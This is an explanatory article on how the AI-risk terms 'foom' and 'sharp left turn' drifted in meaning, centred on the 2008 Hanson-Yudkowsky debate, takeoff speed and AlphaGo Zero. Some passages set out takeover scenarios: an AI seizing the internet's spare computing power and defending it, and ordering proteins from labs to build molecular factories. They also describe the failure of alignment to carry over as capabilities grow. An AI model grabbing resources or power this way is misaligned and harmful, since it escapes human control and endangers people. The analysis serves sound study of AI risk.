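# How "foom", "sharp left turn" and related AI alignment terms changed meaning

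## What these terms are and how a coined term changes meaning

"Foom" and "sharp left turn" are informal names that writers on AI risk gave to two arguments about how AI might become dangerous. Foom originally meant a scenario in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it outstrips the rest of the world. A sharp left turn is the point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its good behaviour does not carry over. Both terms were introduced in blog posts, and some people now use them for claims that the first users never made.

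Two people can therefore disagree about foom without disagreeing about the future. Suppose one uses the word for an AI that rewrites its own code and leaves every rival behind within weeks, and the other uses it for any fast progress in AI. The first says that foom is unlikely. The second, who has watched AI systems improve a great deal in two years, replies that foom is already under way. Each concludes that the other has misjudged where AI is heading, though both might answer no if asked whether a single AI will overtake the world within a month.

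A similar small confusion arose in the debate that made "foom" known. In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson wrote about the worry that the next big innovation would be "unfriendly", meaning that it would let one competitor dominate all the others. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments. He used "unFriendly" to describe an AI's final goals and behaviour, so a mind could be more powerful than everything around it and still be Friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. It took only three comments to settle, presumably because Yudkowsky, who had coined the term, was reading.

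### Alignment and takeoff

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. Choosing those goals is a separate problem. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects that getting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the range of a human mind) to pursue any particular goal will be harder than choosing the goal. An ability or a goal "generalizes" when it carries over to situations unlike those in training. The sharp left turn is the claim that an AI's abilities will generalize but its alignment will not.

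Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, describes a hard takeoff as fast and sudden and a soft takeoff as gradual. That definition combines speed and suddenness, though a takeoff can have one without the other.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* measures suddenness, or discontinuity, by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If scores on a test rose by five points a year for a decade and a new system then adds fifty at once, the jump is worth ten years. The same piece defines a takeoff as continuous when AI follows roughly the path that people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. Some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental", because a curve can be mathematically continuous and still shoot upwards. The measure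 also depends on judgment, since people who extend the old trend differently will disagree about whether a jump took place.

Growth can become very fast without a sudden jump. Suppose an economy doubles in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, with the time halving at each doubling. The total time never exceeds sixteen years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that span. No real economy could keep this up, but the early part of the curve is smooth, and anyone who had spotted the pattern could have forecast the next step. This is called hyperbolic growth. According to AISafety.info, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects growth of this kind in what he calls a "slow takeoff", so a newcomer who takes "slow" literally will badly misunderstand his view.

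Takeoffs also differ in where the change happens. In a local takeoff, it happens inside one project, whose AI gets far ahead of everyone else's. In a global takeoff, firms copy, trade and learn from one another, and the whole economy speeds up roughly together. Yudkowsky thought that the post with the word "unfriendly" in it should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff", since Hanson was listing the factors that decide how far the best competitor outruns the rest, such as how easily ideas leak and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. According to AISafety.info, both men expected very fast change eventually. They disagreed about whether it would come suddenly from one self-improving system or build up across many. Treating "foom" as a word for speed alone therefore leaves out most of their disagreement.

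### Who coined the terms

The debate ran on Overcoming Bias, a group blog until the discussion forum LessWrong opened in 2009, according to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson and Yudkowsky were the blog's main contributors. Later arguments about both terms happened mostly on LessWrong and its sister sites.

Nobody has firmly established who first said "foom". A commenter under the forum post *Anti FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* found nothing earlier than Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" of 19 November 2008, and was not sure that Yudkowsky had coined the word. *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom* gives the same date and describes the post as Hanson's attempt to summarize Yudkowsky's position. The 2013 book dates it to 10 November, which must be a slip, because the post opens with a quotation from another Hanson post that the same book dates to 18 November. Hanson put "Foom" in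 his title without explaining it, and Yudkowsky replied with a curve that comes out "either flat" or "FOOM" and did not ask what Hanson meant. Most likely both already knew the word.

Related ideas already had names by then. The statistician I. J. Good had written of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine able to design better machines sets off a chain of ever more capable successors. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes the passage. When Hanson seemed to give Yudkowsky too much credit, Yudkowsky pointed to Good and said that he himself was "hardly" the inventor of the "hard takeoff" concept.

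By 2011 new readers were coming across "foom" without a definition. In July of that year one of them, Markus Ramikin, asked on the discussion page of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* what the letters stood for. He had skimmed several of the original posts and found that all the participants used the term as if everyone knew it. Another user, Nic Smith, answered the same day that it was not an acronym but shorthand for a "hard takeoff intelligence explosion". Smith also changed the wiki so that a search for "FOOM" led to the article on the intelligence explosion instead of the debate.

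The record for "sharp left turn" is much clearer. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, introduced the term in the post on aiming an AGI, which LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* lists under 15 June 2022. He used it rather casually, writing of "some sort of" sharp left turn and once of a "hard left turn". He added a note for readers who might think he meant recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which an AI's gains in ability help produce its next gains. He wrote that recursive self-improvement is one way to take the turn, but that he was talking about intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

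### Four kinds of change

Semantic drift is a change in what people mean by a word as it passes between speakers. It is common in ordinary English, including the kinds that matter for AI terms.

**Broadening** happens when people apply a word to more things. Hoover began as a brand of vacuum cleaner, but many British people now say they "hoover" their carpets with any brand of machine. "Foom" broadens when a speaker applies it to any quick advance in AI, whoever makes it and by whatever means.

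**Loss of a component claim** is harder to notice because the term keeps its conclusion and loses the mechanism behind it. To decimate a Roman legion was to kill one man in ten, chosen by lot, but a modern newspaper report of a decimated fish stock means only that much of it was destroyed. The review *Sharp Left Turn* describes a loss of this kind among specialists. It takes Soares's term to refer to particular dynamics that could produce a system with general abilities and no alignment to match, and it reports repeated surprise that people in the field had read the post and completely missed that part. They had kept only the observation that capabilities generalize more than alignment does. This is one reader's account and includes no count, but that reader rated the post among the most important of its year despite thinking it had failed to get its ideas across.

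**Narrowing to one component** means that a term comes to refer to only one part of its original meaning. The Greek word behind "diet" meant a way of living, including exercise, while the English word refers to food. Someone who calls every program that improves its own code a foom, even if it improves slowly and little comes of it, uses only the self-improvement part of the meaning and drops the speed and the single winning project.

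**A shift from claim to people** turns the name of an opinion into the name of a group of people. "Leave" was an answer on a British ballot paper in 2016, but "Leavers" soon came to mean a kind of person, whom others expected to hold certain views on much besides the European Union. The essay *Varieties of Doom* reports the same shift around "p(doom)", the probability that a person gives to AI ending in catastrophe. Its author sometimes gave a figure of 12 per cent in private, while warning that "doom" conflated several different ideas. Then a convention arose that anyone above 10 per cent was a "doomer", on the theory that such a number nearly settles what a person should do about AI. The author counted as a doomer under this convention, despite rejecting the theory behind it.

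The first three kinds of change overlap more than the examples suggest. A term that requires four things to be true applies to few possible futures, and it applies to more of them each time speakers drop a requirement. Loss and narrowing therefore usually broaden a term as well. The distinctions are still useful because someone who has dropped the mechanism from a term's meaning will look for different evidence than someone who has kept only the mechanism.

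### Checking a use against the component claims

Both terms combine several claims, and a speaker can accept some while rejecting others. To see how a term's meaning has changed, we can list the claims in the original use and check which ones a later use keeps. The explainer *What is the "sharp left turn"?* already breaks Soares's scenario into three main claims, including that capabilities will generalize to many domains and that alignment techniques which worked before will fail during the transition. Someone who says that a coding model "took a sharp left turn" when it suddenly became good at chemistry keeps the claim about capabilities but says nothing about whether alignment techniques failed.

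Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position gives the fullest early list of what foom involves. In this account, a machine rewrites its own source code and so gets better at improving itself, and in a few days a single computer goes from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. The table compares this with four later explanations, the last from the researcher Steven Byrnes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

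| Use | AI improves itself | How fast | Inside one project | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's summary, 2008 (Hanson and Yudkowsky) | Yes | A few days | Yes, a single computer | Able to take over the world |
| Wiki answer, 2011 (LessWrong) | Yes | Hard takeoff | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Foreword to the debate book, 2013 (Hanson and Yudkowsky) | Yes | Very quickly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
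| AISafety.info | Not required | Quickly and suddenly | Not mentioned | Superintelligence |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Yes | Days, weeks, maybe months | Yes, a small team | Superintelligence |

An omission like this is weak evidence. The foreword introduces a book of more than seven hundred pages, with long arguments about single projects, and its writer had no reason to fit all of that into one sentence. An explicit statement that a term doesn't require some feature is stronger evidence. AISafety.info calls foom "more or less a synonym" of hard takeoff and adds that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, so a reader who learns the word there may use it without implying that mechanism and be correct by that definition. This evidence still needs some caution, because the same entry ties the word to the 2008 debate and describes Yudkowsky's side of it as sudden change driven by local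 recursive self-improvement.

Byrnes, writing seventeen years after Hanson, keeps nearly the whole list and makes one item more definite, specifying that the system needs very little computing power. So a term's meaning doesn't drift at the same rate for every writer, and later uses aren't necessarily looser.

### Vague words and changed minds

A term can change meaning only if it once had a settled one, and "singularity" never did. AISafety.info reports that different versions have stressed the acceleration of technology, the feedback loop of self-improvement, or the impossibility of foreseeing what a superhuman mind would do, and that the AI alignment community now makes little use of the term. Two people who mean different things by it may each be faithful to an early source. "Foom" may have some of the same problem, since Hanson and Yudkowsky used it before either had defined it in their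 exchange, but the argument Hanson set out under that title is specific enough to compare later uses with. The phrase "sharp left turn" was loose, but Soares's note ruled out one misreading from the start.

An author may also change his forecast without changing the meaning of the words he uses. Yudkowsky recalled in 2008 that he used to extrapolate Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, to the date when hardware would match the brain, but he came to think this was silly and stopped. AISafety.info reports that he now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce large leaps before any recursive self-improvement. This is primarily a change in his forecast of how AI will become powerful, though a reader comparing his recent statements with those from 2008 could conclude that "foom" no longer refers to recursive self-improvement. The word's meaning would change only if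 he or his followers began calling the new scenario "foom".

Writers also sometimes redefine a term openly. Forethought's paper states that it uses "recursive self-improvement" in a "very inclusive" sense, covering everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. That definition keeps the paper's readers from being misled, but someone who quotes its conclusion about recursive self-improvement without the definition could mislead others.

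## Foom in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The earliest dated use of "foom" for an AI takeoff seems to be Yudkowsky's, fourteen months before Hanson's "AI Go Foom". In an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog in September 2007, Yudkowsky sorted talk of a "singularity" into three schools, one of which expects an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the feedback cycle behind it "goes FOOM", like a chain of nuclear fissions, with each improvement in intelligence triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. The surviving copy uses a name that the institute took only in 2013, so someone has edited at least the heading since. If the sentence is original, Hanson probably took the word from Yudkowsky, which would explain why Yudkowsky never asked him what it meant. Der Spiegel (2026) still gives the later date, saying that AI researchers were using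 the word "as early as 2008".

The idea of foom is older than the word. In 1998 a contributor to the Extropians mailing list, most likely Yudkowsky, argued in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* that each gain in an AI's intelligence either makes it efficient enough to keep the process going or does not, so progress would come in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". In *Re: singularity logic loop*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied to a list member who already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. In the hardest takeoff that member knew of, the AI writes all the remaining software itself in the last few minutes.

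### An AI that can change how it thinks

Yudkowsky set out the argument most fully in two posts of 1 and 2 December 2008. He argued that inventions such as farming, writing and science had helped people produce others, but that no invention had let them redesign the human brain. An AI, however, runs on code, which a good enough programmer can rewrite.

His example was an AI that is asked to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses such a method itself. It can install the improved version and start its next task with a better memory, and that task may be another improvement to its own code.

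In the second post, *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared this loop to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total paid out grows linearly, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth is proportional to the amount already built up, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Over fifty years, a $1,000 bond at 5 per cent earns $2,500 if the owner spends the interest and about $10,500 if the owner reinvests it each year.

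A commenter correctly replied that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. With m at 0.01 a year, an AI would need almost seventy years to double its ability. Yudkowsky had not claimed that a real AI would follow the equation. His argument for speed was instead that self-improvement is unstable. If slightly better returns lead to more improvements, which raise returns again, small differences compound. The process should then either stall or accelerate rapidly, and progress at a pace familiar to humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. *Seq Rerun Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes the argument by saying that if you turn a process on itself, you should "either see it flatline, or FOOM".

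Some earlier programs had improved themselves and then stopped. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can optimize itself once and run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but it can't then optimize itself further. EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb, and a few of those changes led to others before the process stopped. Yudkowsky thought that such programs were too weak at the start. He expected human programmers to improve an AI through ordinary research until its own improvements were large enough to set off more.

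### The chain reaction in numbers

A short calculation can illustrate the fission comparison of 2007. If every improvement makes k further improvements of the same size possible, one initial improvement leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. The total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
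| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 only doubles the final total, to ten, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 makes the total grow without limit. This is why Yudkowsky could expect a later program to behave entirely differently from earlier ones that had improved themselves a little.

The sum counts rounds but not how long each one takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows how much that matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. Over those fourteen doublings, the neutron level grew about 16,000-fold.

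At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. Each round lasted about a tenth of a second on average, because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that come late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, had produced the same k of 1.0006 alone, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, growing 1,200 times as fast.

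If each round of an AI's self-improvement needs a new chip factory, the takeoff will last for years even if k is well above 1. If the AI can rewrite its software or rent more servers, a round might take minutes. Yudkowsky therefore reserved the term "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly.

The sum also holds k fixed, although the easiest improvements usually come first and later ones take more work. It has no upper limit, whereas physics limits what any given hardware can do. Yudkowsky accepted that a limit exists but thought it was too far above the human brain to affect the prediction. The value of k also doesn't indicate where the improvements take place. The world economy has a k slightly above 1 in this sense, since people reinvest much of what they produce, but no single firm owns the result.

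Yudkowsky used k to separate three positions in the 2013 report. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the return is 3 (in base 10). Reinvesting that 3 raises the return to 3.0013, and reinvesting again adds less than a millionth. In an "intelligence combustion", k is a little above 1, AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up everywhere. In an "intelligence explosion", prompt k is far above 1 and one system gets ahead of the rest. He attributed the combustion position roughly to Hanson, but warned that Hanson had not confirmed it.

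He also denied that he was arguing by analogy, and the denial is partly fair. Uranium shows that a process can change its behaviour abruptly when k passes 1. It doesn't show whether k for an AI will pass 1, and nobody in 2008 could measure k for an AI.

### Would the returns stay high?

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the evolution of the brain. A human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet humans can do vastly more than other primates. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take evolution ten times as long as the step before it. He argued that if better minds had required exponentially more effort, progress should have slowed on the way to humans.

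Chess programs seem to be evidence against this. A program such as Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, needs exponentially more computing power for a steady rise in playing strength, whereas human players seem to improve steadily with steady practice. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to Deep Blue searching through moves while Kasparov had learned the patterns of the game. He argued that an AI that understood its own design would be more like Kasparov. This is plausible, but it assumes that the design of minds has patterns that a mind can learn to exploit. The evidence from brains is also incomplete, because it covers only the progress up to human intelligence, and an AI would have to go beyond that. Yudkowsky himself called such biological analogies "always fraught".

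Self-improvement was only one of Yudkowsky's reasons to expect a jump. In *Hard Takeoff* he imagined an AI whose planned improvements to itself will take fifty years. It then takes over thousands of poorly defended computers, or rents them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement runs on all the new machines. More computing power could push a slowly improving AI past the critical point, as more uranium does for a nuclear pile. He also pointed to raw speed. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, so discovering how to make computers think might bring a large jump.

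Yudkowsky expected the "real FOOM" to begin when an AI could do AI theory as researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard AI textbook, and not just tune its own code. One commenter, Phil Goetz, used "hard takeoff" for a foom that comes without warning. He objected that an AI that must first learn to write textbooks might give the world years or decades of warning. The final stretch could still be very fast. Goetz was separating a fast takeoff from a surprising one, while the word "foom" covered both.

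Goetz also asked how Yudkowsky could refuse to do the mathematics and still rule out a takeoff of moderate speed. Yudkowsky answered with the asteroid Apophis. Predicting exactly where it will go is hard, but one can estimate the size of the keyhole, the small region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. He said a human pace of progress is likewise a small target among all the possible speeds. This reply works only if nothing steers an AI towards that target. But Goetz argued that human researchers would do all the early work, possibly for many years, and that the AI would rely on the human economy for parts even after that. This would tie at least the start of the process to human timescales.

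### The claims inside the word

The original foom combined a cause, a speed, a place and a result. Each can be true without the others.

| Component claim | Yudkowsky's version | A future in which only this part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement is the cause | The AI redesigns the algorithms it thinks with | Human researchers find one missing idea, and their AI jumps ahead within days |
| The takeoff is fast | Weeks or hours, as against years or decades | One AI improves itself for thirty years and slowly leaves everyone behind |
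| The takeoff is local | One project gets far ahead of the rest | Thousands of firms share each improvement, and all of their AIs race ahead together |
| The result is decisive power | Technology that would take humans decades, soon including molecular machines | One AI races ahead in mathematics but cannot turn this into control over anything |

Yudkowsky argued for locality separately, since speed does not guarantee it. He argued that people cannot install an AI's improvements in their own heads, so the first rounds of self-improvement stay inside the machine. Competitors can also shut each other out of some resources. In a comment that he and Hanson reprinted, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that seizes the internet's spare computing power and then defends it against other AIs. He added in *Hard Takeoff* that a large mind is worth more than many small ones. Four chimpanzees do not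 equal one human, and a thousand scientists who talk to each other may not equal one scientist who has read and understood everything they have.

In the 2013 version of the story, the AI uses biology to turn its intelligence into power. It works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of them within seventy-two hours. It uses the products to build molecular factories, and then much faster computers. Each step is a separate prediction, so a critic could accept that an AI would become vastly more intelligent in a week and still doubt that it could build all this by ordering proteins from laboratories.

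In 2008, "foom" was a claim about how an AI's abilities would grow, and it did not include disaster. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that a hard takeoff is neither necessarily bad nor inevitably good, because the outcome depends on the AI's goals. He did think that a hard takeoff raised the stakes, since the goals of the first strongly self-improving AI could determine most of the future. But someone who used "foom" to mean that AI would kill everyone was adding a claim about the AI's goals.

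### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and enter other industries only when its costs are low enough to dominate most of them. He asked readers what would persuade them, as investors, that the plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and counted only three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

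The next day Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a real example. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team for years on an explicit plan to do this. In 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Despite his head start on one of the most powerful inventions of the century, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive even at improving tools.

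Hanson doubted that a trip through time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a tool needs "thousands of small insights" in addition to a few key ones, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If AI is similar, each project depends on the discoveries of others and can't do most of the work itself. So he asked why anyone who doesn't believe in UberTool should believe in a small team of AI minds that takes over the world.

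Hanson's list of competitive factors included others besides leaky ideas and crucial design choices. A lead also grows when past wins bring more resources, and it shrinks when rivals use common standards or buy from one another, because a supplier gains when its customer wins. In the history he cited, the form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas the first farmers and the first industrial nations gained a much smaller advantage. He thought this was mainly because information leaked far more easily by then, which he took as a good sign for the future.

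After Hanson reworded the post, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list. He added several, including "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input for its next round. He said recursivity was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs should build up a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

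Much of the dispute was therefore about which precedent to use. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, in which the first movers did well but others soon copied them. Yudkowsky thought farming was too weak a comparison and preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, after which one species took over the planet. Both sets of precedents are tiny, and neither includes a mind that edits itself. Engelbart's failure shows that better tools don't always produce a runaway loop, but it is weaker evidence about an AI because his team's tools never changed the brains of the people who used them.

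Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about more than speed. Hanson expected people to scan human brains and run the copies, which he called emulations, as software. A firm that can turn any computer into a skilled worker can expand as fast as it can buy computers. In the forecast that Yudkowsky cites, Hanson expects the world economy to double every month to every year, compared with about every two decades now. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky wrote during the debate that most critics of his scenario objected to the "fast" part, while Hanson objected to the "local" part.

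In June 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson held a live debate on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson, who opposed the motion, reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Yudkowsky had lost thirteen votes and Hanson seven, and Hanson put his "win" in quotation marks. He thought one could probably infer little about him from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates.

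### Early trouble with the definition

Three days after "AI Go Foom", Hanson used the word more broadly in the title of another post, "Emulations Go Foom", as *Seq Rerun Emulations Go Foom* records. The post described the route to a takeoff that he thought likeliest. It involved very fast growth, but it began with copied human brains rather than an AI that rewrites its own code. The title was probably just an echo of the earlier one, but a reader who learned the word from those two titles would have concluded that it meant explosive growth of any kind.

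Yudkowsky defined "foom" on 1 December 2008, but the definition did little to settle the word's meaning. He predicted a fast, local increase in capability and explained that "fast" meant weeks or hours. "FOOM" meant "way the hell smarter than anything else around", and able to produce in a short time advances that would take humans decades. Read literally, this makes foom a level of ability that an AI reaches. In *Hard Takeoff* the next day, however, he used the word for an event, writing that the AI "would go FOOM eventually" and that the real foom would "occur".

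Around 2010 or 2011, a critic on LessWrong complained about this definition. He argued that a civilization could reach the same level through slow and steady work. Students in the twenty-ninth century might design molecular machines for homework, but nobody would call the intervening centuries a foom. He wanted the word to mean the rapid progress itself. Someone replied that the definition would make sense if Yudkowsky had been describing the product of a foom and not the process. Another user agreed that the definition was terrible but thought the debate as a whole made the meaning clear enough. This user took foom to mean a process that optimizes itself in an open-ended way, using "open-ended" to exclude a compiler that speeds itself up once and stops. This version kept self-improvement but no longer required speed or a single project.

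The same critic objected when someone else defined foom as quick, recursive self-improvement that leads to indefinitely great influence over the world. He asked how quick it had to be, and when the clock started and stopped. A defender of the term proposed starting the clock when an AI about as intelligent as a bright human goes online, and stopping it when an AI could easily wipe out humanity and would gain nothing by bargaining with humans. This was more precise than anything in Yudkowsky's definition, but other people using the term had no reason to know of one commenter's proposal.

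The critic's best evidence was a user who had put the probability of foom at 0.001 and then admitted, when pressed, to having no clear idea which events that covered. The defender replied that he too thought foom unlikely, but that he had talked to people who disagreed with him and was confident they expected a different world in fifty years, which no choice of definition could explain. He was surely right that the disagreement was real. But giving a probability of 0.001 to an AI that overtakes the world in six weeks is a very different forecast from giving 0.001 to any open-ended self-improvement, and a listener cannot tell from the word "foom" alone which forecast a speaker has made. The critic suggested speaking of degrees of foom and having each speaker state how they were measuring them.

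## How "foom" loosened after the debate

In October 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a new program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go, as support for his side of the foom debate. Self-improvement had been central to his argument in 2008, but AlphaGo Zero had not redesigned itself, so readers could reasonably wonder whether he still thought a foom needed self-improvement.

### AlphaGo Zero

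Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest good moves and another to judge positions. A search procedure used both while playing out many possible continuations. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero as much simpler. It had a single network and learned from games against itself, not from human games. Training adjusted the network to make winning moves more probable, and the adjusted network then played the next games, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. It reached a superhuman level after three days and was the strongest AlphaGo yet. It used four of Google's own AI chips.

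AlphaGo Zero's self-play was self-improvement in a loose sense, since better play produced better games to learn from. But people had written the search procedure and the learning rule, and it could change neither. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 would have rewritten both. He evidently didn't count self-play as self-improvement, because he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

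Yudkowsky mainly disputed Hanson's view of where ability comes from. As he remembered it, Hanson doubted that the overall design of a mind matters much compared with its accumulated knowledge and the specialized parts that many firms supply. If so, centuries of human Go knowledge should have been hard to do without, but AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better. A single laboratory should also have found it hard to get far ahead, since it would depend on components from everyone else, but DeepMind's program needed few components. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build such a program, this was because of Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise.

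The point about a single laboratory is the weakest of these, because a lead that depends on chips and know-how lasts only until others get them. Volunteers later built strong open programs, such as Leela Zero, using similar methods. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that if AlphaGo was significant, it was because it showed that people could put together superhuman AI "in a garage from open code", and that nobody could base a cartel on that.

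Yudkowsky's evidence about speed also mixes two measurements. The final training run took three days, which would be about 24,000 times as fast as humans even if they had needed only two centuries to learn to play Go well. But his remark about things that look like foom refers to the two years in which Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than they did. Human researchers made that progress by improving and simplifying the design, and two years is much longer than the "weeks or hours" of his 2008 definition. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that progress on a narrower system should not look like this if general AI were going to arrive slowly, with help from a whole market of suppliers.

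Hanson replied the day after the essay appeared on LessWrong. He had already agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. The issue for him was whether one small system could "foom" and beat the rest of the world on a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. He thought success at a board game was little evidence about that. Computers have long sorted lists better than people can, and statistical methods such as linear regression also give superhuman results with a simple, general tool. These tools have not brought human-level AI, because most real problems need complicated combinations of many tools. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool. He imagined an opponent replying that the first team to find the last simple tool needed might then foom. Hanson disagreed because he thought simple tools alone would not be enough, but he accepted that neither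 view could easily be proven wrong.

Hanson had made a similar argument on Overcoming Bias after an earlier Facebook post in which Yudkowsky cited progress in Go as evidence for his side. As in 2008, Hanson thought that most of the value of innovation came from many small steps, although a single big step could sometimes make a large difference to a firm's product.

Hanson was right that one success can't show how many more are needed. But several readers reasonably objected that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. Earlier game programs had relied on many details specific to their game, and DeepMind had improved its program by removing such details. One reader suggested a better test, whether AI systems become more capable over many years without becoming more complicated.

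Some evidence of that kind came later. After GPT-3 was released in 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. These language models combined a simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialized programs without extra training for each task. This partly answers Hanson's complaint about breadth, but it gives less support to the idea of a local takeoff, since several companies soon had models of similar ability.

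In 2017, neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson used "foom" in a way that required self-improvement. Yudkowsky applied the word, qualified by "look like", to rapid progress in one game. Hanson kept the idea of one project beating everyone else, and in the scenario he argued against, a team fooms by finding the last tool it needs. A Go program could therefore be evidence of something like foom in Yudkowsky's sense but almost irrelevant to foom in Hanson's.

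### Whether Yudkowsky dropped self-improvement

In February 2020 Matthew Barnett wrote in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that recursive self-improvement was the mechanism behind foom, "though Yudkowsky later suggested that this wasn't necessary". The most likely source is Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero essay. Its sentence about things that look like foom begins "Though it wasn't necessary to my argument", and a quick reader could take "it" to mean self-improvement, which he had just mentioned. But the grammar points to the speed of progress in Go, extra evidence that his 2008 argument had not needed. Later in the essay he wrote that he had put "a lot of emphasis" on recursive self-improvement in the debate, and that the debate could start to settle in favour of fast gains before reaching "what I saw as the good parts".

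Barnett was therefore right about rapid gains, but Yudkowsky probably had not changed his mind about foom. Saying that something looks like a foom is weaker than saying that it is one. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky distinguished rapid gains from foom more clearly. He wrote that he could imagine people scaling a system to somewhat superhuman levels without recursive self-improvement, and that fast gains could come "well before anything like a FOOM started". Elsewhere he predicted that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would "go Foom", but he was less sure how far below that level the process could begin. In both remarks, foom is a further event that might follow rapid progress.

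Yudkowsky's claim that events had gone even further his way than he expected is also open to dispute. In one online exchange, a participant argued that the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had contradicted both men. The participant thought Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a single "secret sauce" of intelligence, and wrong to treat the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as almost nothing, since AI had taken time to cross the range of human ability in one game after another.

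### From a mechanism to a speed

Other people had stretched the word almost from the start. In his Overcoming Bias post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky complained about people who told him that humanity was "already going through a FOOM". A commenter replied that he was one of them, arguing that earlier generations had used their brainpower to choose mates, which shaped later brains, and that the computer industry had been improving itself for decades. Used this way, "foom" still means a feedback loop but no longer requires an AI, a short timescale or a single project.

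*Size of the smallest recursively self improving AI*, a LessWrong thread from about 2011, contains more examples. One user suggested that *Homo sapiens* was a foom, and another called a baby "a machine for going FOOM". The user who started the thread objected to the first suggestion because big-brained parents did not use their brains to design bigger-brained babies, so the improvement still came from evolution. Another user posted a joke program, a few lines of Python that double a number named "AI_goodness" forever, which would be hard to exclude if the definition required only improvement without limit.

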